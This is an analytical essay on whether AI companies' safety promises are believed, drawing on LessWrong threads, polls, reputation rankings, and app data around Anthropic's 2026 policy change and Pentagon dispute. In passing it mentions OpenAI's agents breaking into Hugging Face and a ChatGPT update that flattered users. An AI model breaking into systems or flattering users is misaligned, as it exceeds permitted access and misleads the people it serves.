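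Others blamed the people who had believed the commitment. One wrote that no company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars in investment would keep such a commitment for long. Another participant in the wider dispute, who was more sympathetic to Anthropic than most, distinguished between current intentions, commitments that extreme events might override, and solemn vows. In that participant's view, LessWrong's readers tend to hear a vow when someone has only described an intention.

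This explains some of the anger, but it doesn't fully excuse Anthropic. Moskovitz and Gwern each came away from talking to Amodei with a similar understanding, so rumour can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic also benefited from seeming more restrained than its competitors, since some people were deciding whether to work there or give it money. Without a record of the conversations, nobody can tell whether Amodei made a promise, changed his mind or spoke loosely. It is easier to fault the company for what it did after the launch. Once the confusion was public, a short statement could have cleared it up, and even one of Anthropic's defenders was disappointed that none had appeared.

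A commenter in that summer's LessWrong thread on the next model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, had asked Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. The commenter thought this was at least coherent, because under its safety framework Anthropic bases release decisions on the harm a model could do, regardless of what other companies sell.

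In an informal poll on LessWrong, most participants did not think that releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI. When someone cited the poll as a sign that people found the release reasonable, another member objected that breaking a commitment about releases was bad whether or not it had directly raised the risk.

Most of those polled saw no added danger in the launch. The critics trusted Anthropic less because the launch contradicted something they thought the company had told them, and several went on to doubt its written safety framework too. One imagined a future in which Anthropic's AI reached a dangerous level of ability, readers expected the company to pause, and it replied that its leadership considered the safeguards sufficient. This differs from the usual account of how launches damage credibility, in which people doubt a company's word after seeing it take a risk.

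### Later launches

Even on LessWrong, much of the launch discussion of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about what the model could do rather than company promises. One person gave it a series of mathematical puzzles and compared it to a not very good undergraduate at a good university. Another had it write a program that prints a modified copy of itself.

In the same thread, a commenter used the new model's results to question a safety rule. Anthropic reported that the model solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, up from 38% for Claude 3 Opus, and that it had not reached the threshold at which the company's framework required a full set of safety tests. That threshold was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The commenter asked whether the threshold was too high if a model could improve this much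 without reaching it.

Another commenter thought a company might pass the threshold unnoticed in two steps. It could first use three times as much computing power to train a smaller model for longer. The result would be cheaper to run than the previous model but no more capable. It could then triple the computing power again to train a larger and much better model. Each step would stay below fourfold, although the total increase would be ninefold. A third person answered that under a sensible measure of effective compute, the first two models would be equal because they perform equally well, so only the second step would count. But Anthropic had not explained its calculation in enough detail to settle the matter.

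By 2026 critics had more past announcements to compare. That April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find thousands of unpatched security flaws. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay that appeared on Hacker News in June, compares the announcement with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model that it considered too dangerous to release in full. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team and publicly argued for that decision, later co-founded Anthropic.

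*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* relies on dates because, in its author's words, "I cannot see inside the company and neither can you." Anyone can check dates, and the essay corrects its author's earlier claim that Amodei held GPT-2 back, crediting Clark's team instead. But the dates are weak evidence of motive. Clark may have been involved in two similar announcements seven years apart because such warnings make good publicity, or because both models worried the people who built them. The essay's title goes further than the dates support, since it implies that Anthropic's promises have no credibility when keeping them is expensive.

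### The press

Journalists reach far more people than LessWrong does, but there is little systematic research on what they write about safety promises when a product launches. Pessianzadeh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that debate and media coverage intensify around major AI announcements, but that finding does not show whether reporters check a company's commitments.

A journalist and forum users treated the same facts about Claude 3 very differently. *Claude 3*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, tested Anthropic's performance claims by giving the model the same tasks it had recently given Google's Gemini. It found that Claude 3 "seems to be the real deal". On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Anthropic reported a score of 86.8% for Opus, against 86.4% for GPT-4. For someone choosing a chatbot, that small lead meant that ChatGPT had a serious competitor, while LessWrong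 users treated such leads as evidence in an argument about whether Anthropic had kept its word.

Three articles on GPT-6 Astra from September 2026 show some of the range of press coverage, though they can't represent the press as a whole. Axios used OpenAI's phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" in its headline and reported who would get the model first. Android Central, written for owners of phones and other devices, said OpenAI had launched Astra "with hacking risks in check" and explained what security work ordinary users could ask it to do. Forlini wrote about the risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards.

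Android Central's headline mentioned safety because OpenAI had restricted what customers could do with the product. But the headline also presented OpenAI's safeguards as good enough, which the company still needed to prove. Of the three articles, only Forlini's tested a written promise, and it followed The Midas Project's accusation. A reporter on a launch-day deadline can try out a chatbot or summarise an announcement, but has little time to compare hundreds of pages of system cards with a company's earlier commitments.

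When a company makes its safety framework part of the news, reporters can explain it to a wide audience, as Axios did when OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August. Companies have less reason to publicize a missed requirement, so readers are more likely to hear about it later, if a watchdog notices.

### Who judges the promise

Most Reddit users judge whether a product works and what it will let them do, and much of the launch coverage focuses on the same questions. The people who judge whether a company has kept its word are mainly LessWrong regulars, watchdogs and a few reporters. People seem to keep track of promises when they have a stake in them, as investors and prospective employees do, or when checking them is their job. Technical knowledge doesn't explain the difference. In the Reddit study, posts by software developers and academics expressed trust more often than distrust, while posts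 by AI ethicists and advocacy groups expressed distrust more often. These groups are approximate because GPT-5.1 inferred each poster's background from the post.

This audience is tiny compared with ChatGPT's user base, but frontier labs need some of the people in it. Moskovitz had money to invest, and researchers who care about safety can choose where to work. A company can therefore lose investment or researchers over their doubts, even if its customers never hear of the dispute.

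Some commenters have extended their conclusions about Anthropic to other labs. One in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet thread advised readers to treat any lab's commitment as a statement of what it currently expects to do unless that proves hard or costly. The commenter excepted only commitments that could get the company sued or fined by a regulator if it broke them.

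## What surveys show about trust in AI companies

People who post about AI on Reddit or LessWrong may think differently from everyone else, but surveys also reach people who never post about it. Surveys give fairly clear evidence that few Americans trust AI companies, and less clear evidence of how that trust has changed. They are poor evidence of whether product launches caused the changes, because launches compete for attention with layoffs, elections, lawsuits and scientists' warnings.

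### How much people trust AI companies

About three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 45% had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Some of the distrust may fade, since the poll came at a bad time for the industry. OpenAI had just released its first model rated Critical, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and the attack on Hugging Face had happened two months earlier.

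In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Since 24% of respondents trusted the leaders, at least 10% of respondents, or about two in five of those who trusted the leaders, must have also supported the standards. Support for the standards therefore doesn't necessarily indicate distrust.

Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey in June. YouGov ran it online for the company between November 1 and December 11, 2025, so the answers don't reflect events in 2026. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic presented the results alongside its own policy proposals, which include compulsory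 independent testing, so it had some reason to favor a finding that people want outside control. But it had little reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll described in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) came closer to the subject of safety promises. It found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. Even this result doesn't measure whether people find the companies' promises credible, because someone can believe that a company will keep its promises and still think they are too weak.

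| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nov–Dec 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Trust in AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept 2026 | 1,202 adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% have "a lot" or "some" |
| Lange (Reuters/Ipsos) | Sept 2026 | 1,277 adults | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they haven't |

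The gap between 15% and 24% doesn't mean that trust rose. Letting companies make the decisions requires more confidence than having "some" trust in their leaders. The samples also differ, since Anthropic's included 16- and 17-year-olds and came from a panel of people who had signed up to take surveys.

In Anthropic's survey, the roughly 6% of respondents who used AI every day both at work and in their private lives trusted AI companies more than other respondents did. They also trusted every other institution more, which suggests that heavy users are more trusting to begin with. Despite this greater trust, they supported government involvement in AI about as much as everyone else did (74% against 71%).

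Polls about named executives are less specific than they look, because many Americans don't know who the executives are. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports a CNBC/Generation Lab survey of 18- to 34-year-olds in which about three-quarters did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI and roughly 70% distrusted Sam Altman. Euronews (2026) puts distrust at 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft and 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data analysis software. But Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65% with Altman in October.

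It is hard to believe that three-quarters of young people had formed an opinion of Amodei's conduct, even if they may know these executives better than their parents do. Many were probably giving their opinion of AI bosses in general. If they had been reacting to launches, they should have rated Altman worse than Amodei, since OpenAI had made most of the embarrassing ones. Few people in Navigator's survey had a view of either man, and those who did disliked the two about equally. Altman was rated 22% unfavourable to 13% favourable, and Amodei 12% to 6%.

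Distrust of AI companies extends beyond the United States. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had negative opinions of AI firms, although they disliked tobacco and gambling firms far more. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five Britons aren't fans of the AI giants.

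None of these questions is about whether a company would keep a particular promise. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), which Americans answered in November, is typical. Because the question is about trustworthiness "in general", a low rating may reflect doubt that OpenAI would ever stop work on a dangerous model, or anger about electricity bills near a data centre. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) came a little closer by asking whether AI companies are "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products". Respondents most readily credited the companies with practical qualities, such as giving people access to information and helping scientific research. Reddit users, too, mostly praised AI for being useful.

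### How opinion has changed

Bentley University and Gallup have asked Americans since 2023 whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025. Before this drop, trust had risen gradually for two years, and it is still somewhat higher than in 2023 or 2024. The question covers any business that uses AI, including banks that screen loan applications with it, and not just AI companies such as OpenAI.

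The share of Americans who believe that AI does more harm than good followed a similar course. It was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

Trust improved during the two years when OpenAI released GPT-4o, reportedly after rushed safety tests, and Google put its models into one product after another. This is evidence against the argument that launches generally reduce trust. The argument fits the following year better, when OpenAI released Sora 2 and families sued over suicides. But Americans also became more worried about work that year. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, while the share who trusted businesses with AI fell from 30% to 20%. Fear of unemployment explains this loss of trust at least as well as deepfakes do. Gallup carried out the latest survey in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and GPT-6 Astra, so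 neither affected the results.

The Pew Research Center has asked a broader question for longer. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. Most of the rise happened quickly, from 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, to 52% by August 2023.

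This is the largest change in any of these surveys, and it coincided with the most important launch, that of ChatGPT. But those eight months also included an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a public statement by leading AI executives that the technology might cause human extinction. People may have been alarmed by what ChatGPT could do, by what its makers said about the technology, or both. Pew's respondents were also describing their feelings about AI, which needn't involve any judgement of OpenAI. After three more years of launches, the figure in 2026 was again 52%.

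In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) checked how much such results depend on wording. Roser, who runs the website Our World in Data, compared five American surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, all of which recruited people at random. Roser excluded polls that anyone can sign up for because in one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

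Question wording strongly affects survey results. Many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one, and only 9% chose the positive answer in the Pew and Gallup surveys. When Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 34% said more good. The 9% and 34% figures aren't directly comparable, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey. Trends are best measured by comparing a question only with its own earlier results. Pew treats its answers as one series, although its 2021 question was worded slightly differently, beginning with a definition and referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs".

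Quinnipiac's repeat of its own question is more informative. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives barely changed, from 55% in March 2026 to 53% in September. Between those two polls, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI released a model that it rated Critical. The polls could detect a change in opinion over that period, since opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own community rose from 65% to 72%.

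Favourable views of AI rose soon after that. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found 42% of Americans favourable to AI and 51% unfavourable in September 2026. In its next survey, on October 1–5, 46% were favourable and 45% unfavourable, a net improvement of 10 points in about a month. With samples of 1,000 people, chance can easily shift a net figure by 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but may be smaller than it looks.

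Republicans' views improved by 16 points, and those of men aged 55 and over by 22. Just before the October survey, Donald Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and called for the industry to regulate itself, which might have encouraged his supporters. But 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the event. Republicans' October result was also close to their December 2025 result, so the September result may have been unusually low.

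Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found in August that people disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence over lawmakers. By October, 56% of Americans were using AI every week, seven points more than in December. Even among people with an unfavourable view of AI, 35% used it. A company can therefore gain customers from a launch without gaining trust.

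Surveys outside the United States give another reason to doubt that launches drive public opinion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from spring 2025. The share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59% in a year, while the share who said these products made them nervous rose slightly, to 52%. In India, the share who were nervous rose by 14 points. Companies release the main chatbots in most of these countries at about the same time, so something local must determine how people respond to them.

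### OpenAI at 68th, twice

The most useful source for judging whether a launch has harmed the company responsible is the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly reputation ranking of the 100 companies most on Americans' minds. General questions about "AI companies" can't show this.

OpenAI first appeared in the ranking in 2024, in 68th place. Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* gives its score as 71.8, compared with 77.5 for Microsoft in 18th place and 81.2 for Nvidia in first. In 2026, OpenAI was 68th again, according to Axios (2026), while Anthropic was 15th. Between the two rankings, members of OpenAI's safety team resigned, the company released Sora 2 and a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and it faced lawsuits over suicides.

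On its face, this is strong evidence against the idea that careless launches ruin a company's reputation. But a rank is a crude measure. In 2024 only 5.7 points separated 18th place from 68th, so one point was worth about nine places. About 325 people rate each company. If their individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points (a guess, but a reasonable one for a 100-point scale), the margin of error on a company's score is

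1.96 × 20 / √325 ≈ 2.2 points,

or some 19 places. OpenAI could have lost a couple of points' worth of goodwill and landed on the same rank by luck. It could also have fallen in 2025 and recovered.

Harris also changed its scoring. Its earlier model had nine dimensions of reputation (Axios, 2025). For 2026, it added "relevance" (how present and meaningful a company is in society) and dropped growth, innovation, values and good causes (Axios, 2026). Average scores differed by only 0.1 points between the two models, but an average can hide larger changes for individual companies. OpenAI is an obvious candidate for a larger change, since hardly any company has become more present in people's lives. Dropping "values" may also have removed a dimension on which people would have rated it poorly.

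Anthropic's high ranking needs a different caution because Harris asks people to rate only companies they are at least somewhat familiar with. In a Caltech survey, 74% of respondents had heard of OpenAI and 47% had heard of Anthropic. The people rating Anthropic were therefore a narrower group, probably with more interest in technology. Harris also collected the ratings between February 13 and March 3, 2026, which overlapped with Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon. These circumstances help explain how Anthropic could rank 15th for reputation in the spring while most young Americans said in August that they distrusted its chief executive.

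Nvidia ranked first for reputation in 2024, although Axios remarked that most consumers don't use its products directly and couldn't say exactly what they do. A company can have an excellent reputation without the public seeing any of its launches, and perhaps partly because the public doesn't see them.

### Party politics

OpenAI's rank has stayed steady, but opinion of it has become much more partisan. In 2024 its score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap between the parties was 12 points. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was 1 point.

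Suppose that OpenAI's overall score stayed at 71.8, leaving aside people who belong to neither party. In 2024 Democrats would have given it about 71.3 and Republicans 72.3. If the gap then grew from 1 point to 12, Democrats would give it 65.8 and Republicans 77.8. Each group's score would have moved 5.5 points in opposite directions, leaving the average unchanged. Anyone who looked only at Democrats would see a company losing trust after a series of reckless launches, even though Republicans would have come to like it more after the same launches.

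The Harris Poll (2026) attributes the change to politics and economics. In the last decade, Democrats viewed technology companies more favorably than Republicans did because the companies seemed sympathetic to progressive values. Since 2024 this has steadily reversed. Democrats worry more about lost jobs and about power and wealth concentrating in a few companies, while Trump's administration has embraced AI as a source of American strength. Axios also reported widening partisan gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. The gap for Nvidia is important because the company makes chips, so no chatbot scandal explains it.

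Anthropic's narrow gap fits this explanation too. The company had angered the administration early in 2026 by refusing to lift limits on the military's use of its models, so Democrats had less reason to associate it with Trump.

Party politics doesn't fully explain distrust of AI companies. In the Gallup survey, Republicans' trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41% to 35%, the largest drop of any political group, although Republicans remained the most trusting. American party loyalties can't explain British distrust either. Politics may also shape how people react to launches. For example, a Democrat who already suspects OpenAI of being too close to the president may find Sora more offensive than a Republican does. An annual poll can't separate these possibilities.

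The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Pew found a much smaller gap, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI. Any study of a launch's effect should report the parties separately, because opposite shifts in the two parties can cancel out in the combined figure.

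### What a poll of 1,000 people can miss

Suppose that a pollster questions 1,000 people before a launch and another 1,000 after it, and that about 25% of people trust AI companies. Even if nobody changes their mind, the two results will differ somewhat, because the pollster has spoken to different people. The difference that chance would exceed only one time in 20 is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1000 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 1000) ≈ 0.038,

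or 3.8 percentage points. A fall from 25% to 22% could therefore be nothing but luck. And if trust really fell by 4 points, the two polls would still fail to show a statistically significant change nearly half the time.

Real polls are slightly less precise than this because pollsters give extra weight to groups they found hard to reach. Quinnipiac's poll of 1,202 people had a margin of error of 3.5 points, compared with 2.8 for a simple random sample of that size. Increasing the margin of error in the example by the same proportion raises the smallest detectable change to nearly 5 points.

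Most launches are unlikely to move national trust that far, even if they strongly affect the people who notice them. If one person in five hears about a launch, and trust among those people falls from 25% to 15%, national trust falls by only 2 points. A pollster would need well over 3,600 people in each survey to detect that reliably, because a 2-point difference only just reaches significance at 3,600. There is also less trust to lose than there was, since the 45% of Americans who have no trust at all in AI leaders can't report less after the next launch.

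An ordinary poll that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that there was none, but it does limit how large the effect is likely to have been. If a launch had lowered public trust in AI companies by 10 points, two polls of 1,000 people would almost certainly have shown it.

### Surveys around a launch

None of the surveys described here compares answers from just before and just after a launch, and none is an experiment that showed some people a launch or an incident and others something else. The polls that come closest show why such evidence would be useful.

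Reuters and Ipsos have asked regularly since March 2026 whether AI is having a positive or negative effect on society. The share answering "negative" rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on September 20, the highest so far. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two polls, on September 3. But if the August sample was about as large as September's, the 3-point change could be due to chance.

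Even a larger rise might have had causes other than Astra. Coxon resigned that month, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Lange reported that 69% of respondents had followed the news that leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Most product launches probably get less attention than that. AI companies' warnings about AI may have influenced opinion more that month than anything they released.

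Anthropic may already have better data. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, in the middle of Anthropic's six-week survey of nearly 52,000 people. If respondents answered at an even rate, about 8,900 took part in the week before the launch and as many in the week after. With samples of that size, a change in trust of about 1.5 percentage points would be detectable. The comparison would be imperfect because people who answer a survey early differ from those who need reminders, and Anthropic released a new model of its own on November 24. But it would cost almost nothing, and Anthropic plans to repeat the survey.

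An experiment could separate the effect of a launch from the effect of other news. A researcher could randomly assign people to read a short report about a launch, a report about an incident such as the Hugging Face attack, or an unrelated article, and then ask all of them how likely they think OpenAI would be to hold back a dangerous model if a rival had just released one. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups larger than sampling error must come from what they read. Asking about a specific promise would also measure credibility directly, which the polls don't. Including a launch at which the company visibly limited the product would show whether caution raises belief in a promise as much as haste lowers it.

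The results would probably overstate the effect of real launches, since the participants would have to read about them, and the answers they gave a few minutes later might not last. A follow-up survey after a month could show how much of the effect remained. That survey and a poll of how many people had heard of the launch would together give a reasonable estimate of how a launch affects public opinion.

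## Anthropic's changed pledge and public refusal in February 2026

National polls are too infrequent to show how people responded to a particular event, but analytics firms estimate app installs and deletions daily. In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic weakened a written safety promise that few of its customers are likely to have read. Two days later, it publicly refused to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. The week therefore allows a rough comparison of how people responded to a change in a company's documents and to a public act.

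### The sequence of events

- **Tuesday, February 24.** Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, without the old pledge to pause training. On the same day Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Dario Amodei until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, Anthropic would lose a $200 million contract and go on what was effectively a government blacklist, according to CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026).
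- **Thursday, February 26.** Amodei refused in a public statement.
- **Friday, February 27.** Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually kept for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon.
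- **Saturday, February 28.** Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store.
- **Monday, March 2.** OpenAI announced stricter contract language on surveillance. Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reported.
- **Wednesday, March 4.** Anthropic received the letter that made the designation formal, and Amodei said the next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that the company would challenge it in court.

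### The old pledge and the new one

In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic publicly promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stricter security, Anthropic would "pause training" until that security was ready. In the new version, Anthropic moved the most demanding protections into its recommendations for the whole industry and added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans for better protection became "not hard commitments but rather public goals", on which it would publicly grade itself.

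Anthropic changed the pledge mainly because of competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped training models while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. American politics had also turned against regulation. Finally, one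 company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone, and Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

CP24 found no clear link between the new policy and Hegseth's ultimatum. Anthropic published the policy with a safety roadmap and its first Risk Report, so it must have been working on the change for much longer than a day.

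The old promise was weaker than it sounded because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The footnote was similar to OpenAI's escape clause. GovAI noted that many readers had understood the pledge to pause as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. This resembles the earlier dispute over whether Anthropic had promised to release only second-best models.

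The new policy also keeps some commitments to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong safety case. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and it has not yet matched them. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, when keeping a promise to pause would hurt Anthropic most.

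Anthropic wrote that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and letting less careful rivals get ahead. This means it withdrew the promise before anyone could learn whether it would keep it. That was more honest than waiting and then using the footnote. GovAI's analysts, who had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, reacted negatively at first but came to view the change more favorably, partly for this reason. They still saw a loss, because releasing a model in breach of the old pledge would have brought heavy public scrutiny, while a Risk Report that admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway probably won't.

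### What Anthropic refused and OpenAI accepted

Amodei's refusal was narrower than many of his admirers may have assumed. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei answered that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He objected to two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work and the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine. He also thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable for them.

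OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and it bars the AI from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that its deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's original contract because OpenAI would also provide the models only through the cloud, keep control of their safeguards, and have its own staff involved. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that the government official Jeremy Lewin said Anthropic was offered the same compromise and rejected it.

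The difference mattered most for surveillance. Amodei had pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a ban on unlawful surveillance would still allow this. OpenAI's March 2 amendment explicitly covered data bought from commercial sources. The public protest may have contributed to this change, since Altman admitted the same day that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement.

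People can misread a conspicuous act as easily as a policy document, and many of the protesters were angry about a cruder version of the deal than the one OpenAI described. Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026) quotes a statement by QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, that OpenAI had agreed to uses "including killer robots and mass surveillance". OpenAI's published terms don't say that, although critics could reasonably doubt how well the limits in those terms would hold.

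### Downloads, uninstalls and sentiment

Most of the widely reported figures come from firms that estimate app use or track online discussion. Lee (2026) published estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Digiday's *In graphic detail* gathered others from Similarweb, which also estimates app downloads, and Pulsar, which scores how positively people discuss a brand.

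| Measure | Source | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's rank in the US App Store | Lee (Sensor Tower) | 1st on February 28 | 124th on January 28 |
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT | Lee (Sensor Tower) | Up 295% on February 28 | The day before |
| Claude downloads | Digiday (Similarweb) | 185,510 on March 1, up 69% | The day before |
| ChatGPT downloads | Digiday (Similarweb) | 312,210 on March 1, up 4% | The day before |
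| Anthropic's sentiment score out of 100 | Digiday (Pulsar) | 63.9 | 61.2 before the deal |
| OpenAI's sentiment score out of 100 | Digiday (Pulsar) | 49.3 | 55.5 before the deal |

The App Store chart mostly reflects recent downloads, so an app that nearly everyone already has can lose first place without losing users. The chart also leaves out Android phones. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Claude was fifth on Google Play on March 2 and ChatGPT was second. ChatGPT regained first place on Apple's chart little more than a week after losing it, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* called the backlash short-lived.

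A rise of 295% means that almost four times as many people deleted ChatGPT as on the day before. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes it each day, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. Sensor Tower also made a more useful comparison over a longer period, in which uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 ran at about three times the average of the previous 30 days. Deleting the app doesn't close a user's account, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

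The number of people who used the app changed much less. Lee reports that ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but were only 2% lower than a week earlier. Part of the weekend fall was probably because fewer people work or study on weekends. Visits to ChatGPT's American website were 17% lower on Sunday, March 1, than on Monday, February 23, a difference that may also partly reflect the weekend.

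Similarweb's percentages favour Claude because it started with fewer downloads. Calculating from those percentages, Claude had about 110,000 downloads on February 28 and gained about 76,000 the next day, while ChatGPT had about 301,000 and gained about 11,000. Interest in Claude did increase, but more people were still downloading ChatGPT. Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT's downloads rose slightly on March 1, whereas Sensor Tower estimates that they fell by 5% in the United States that day. A difference of a few percentage points between two days is therefore too small to interpret, although both firms show a large jump for Claude.

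Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. At that ratio, if Claude doubled its users by drawing only from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would lose less than 2% of its audience. Claude's user base could therefore grow by a huge percentage while national public opinion barely changed.

Pulsar's scores describe the tone of online discussion, and a few angry people can write a large share of the posts. The gap between the two companies' scores grew from 5.7 points to 14.6 (Digiday gives the earlier gap as 4, which doesn't match its own figures). About 70% of the change came from OpenAI's fall and the rest from Anthropic's gain. One-star reviews of ChatGPT, which rose by 775% on the Saturday, are even weaker evidence. Sensor Tower counted just over 5,000 of them on March 2, and a campaign can easily produce that many for an app with 900 million weekly users.

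### Other reasons to switch

Claude was already becoming more popular. Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Claude rose from 42nd in the App Store before they aired to the top ten, which it entered for the first time on February 13. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it stayed there, but Lee's figures imply that it was below 20th on February 22. If Lee is right, the effect of the advertisements had largely worn off before the dispute became public. The ads in ChatGPT don't explain why so many people left on one particular Saturday, though they may have annoyed people into leaving.

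The analytics firm Apptopia disputed the popular explanation for Claude's success. The March edition of its *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) largely credited a better product and install campaigns, "not necessarily consumer support in the face of government scrutiny". Claude had been climbing since late January, and the share of its users who stopped using it had fallen from 55% in August to 36% in February.

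This explains the long climb better than the sudden jump. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude's American downloads grew by 37% on February 27 and by another 51% on February 28, as news of the refusal and its consequences spread. The April edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that Claude's share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March. Apptopia's head of research said the growth "looks like a step function, not a trend line". Better features, including a tool for importing a chatbot's memory of its user, probably helped to keep the newcomers.

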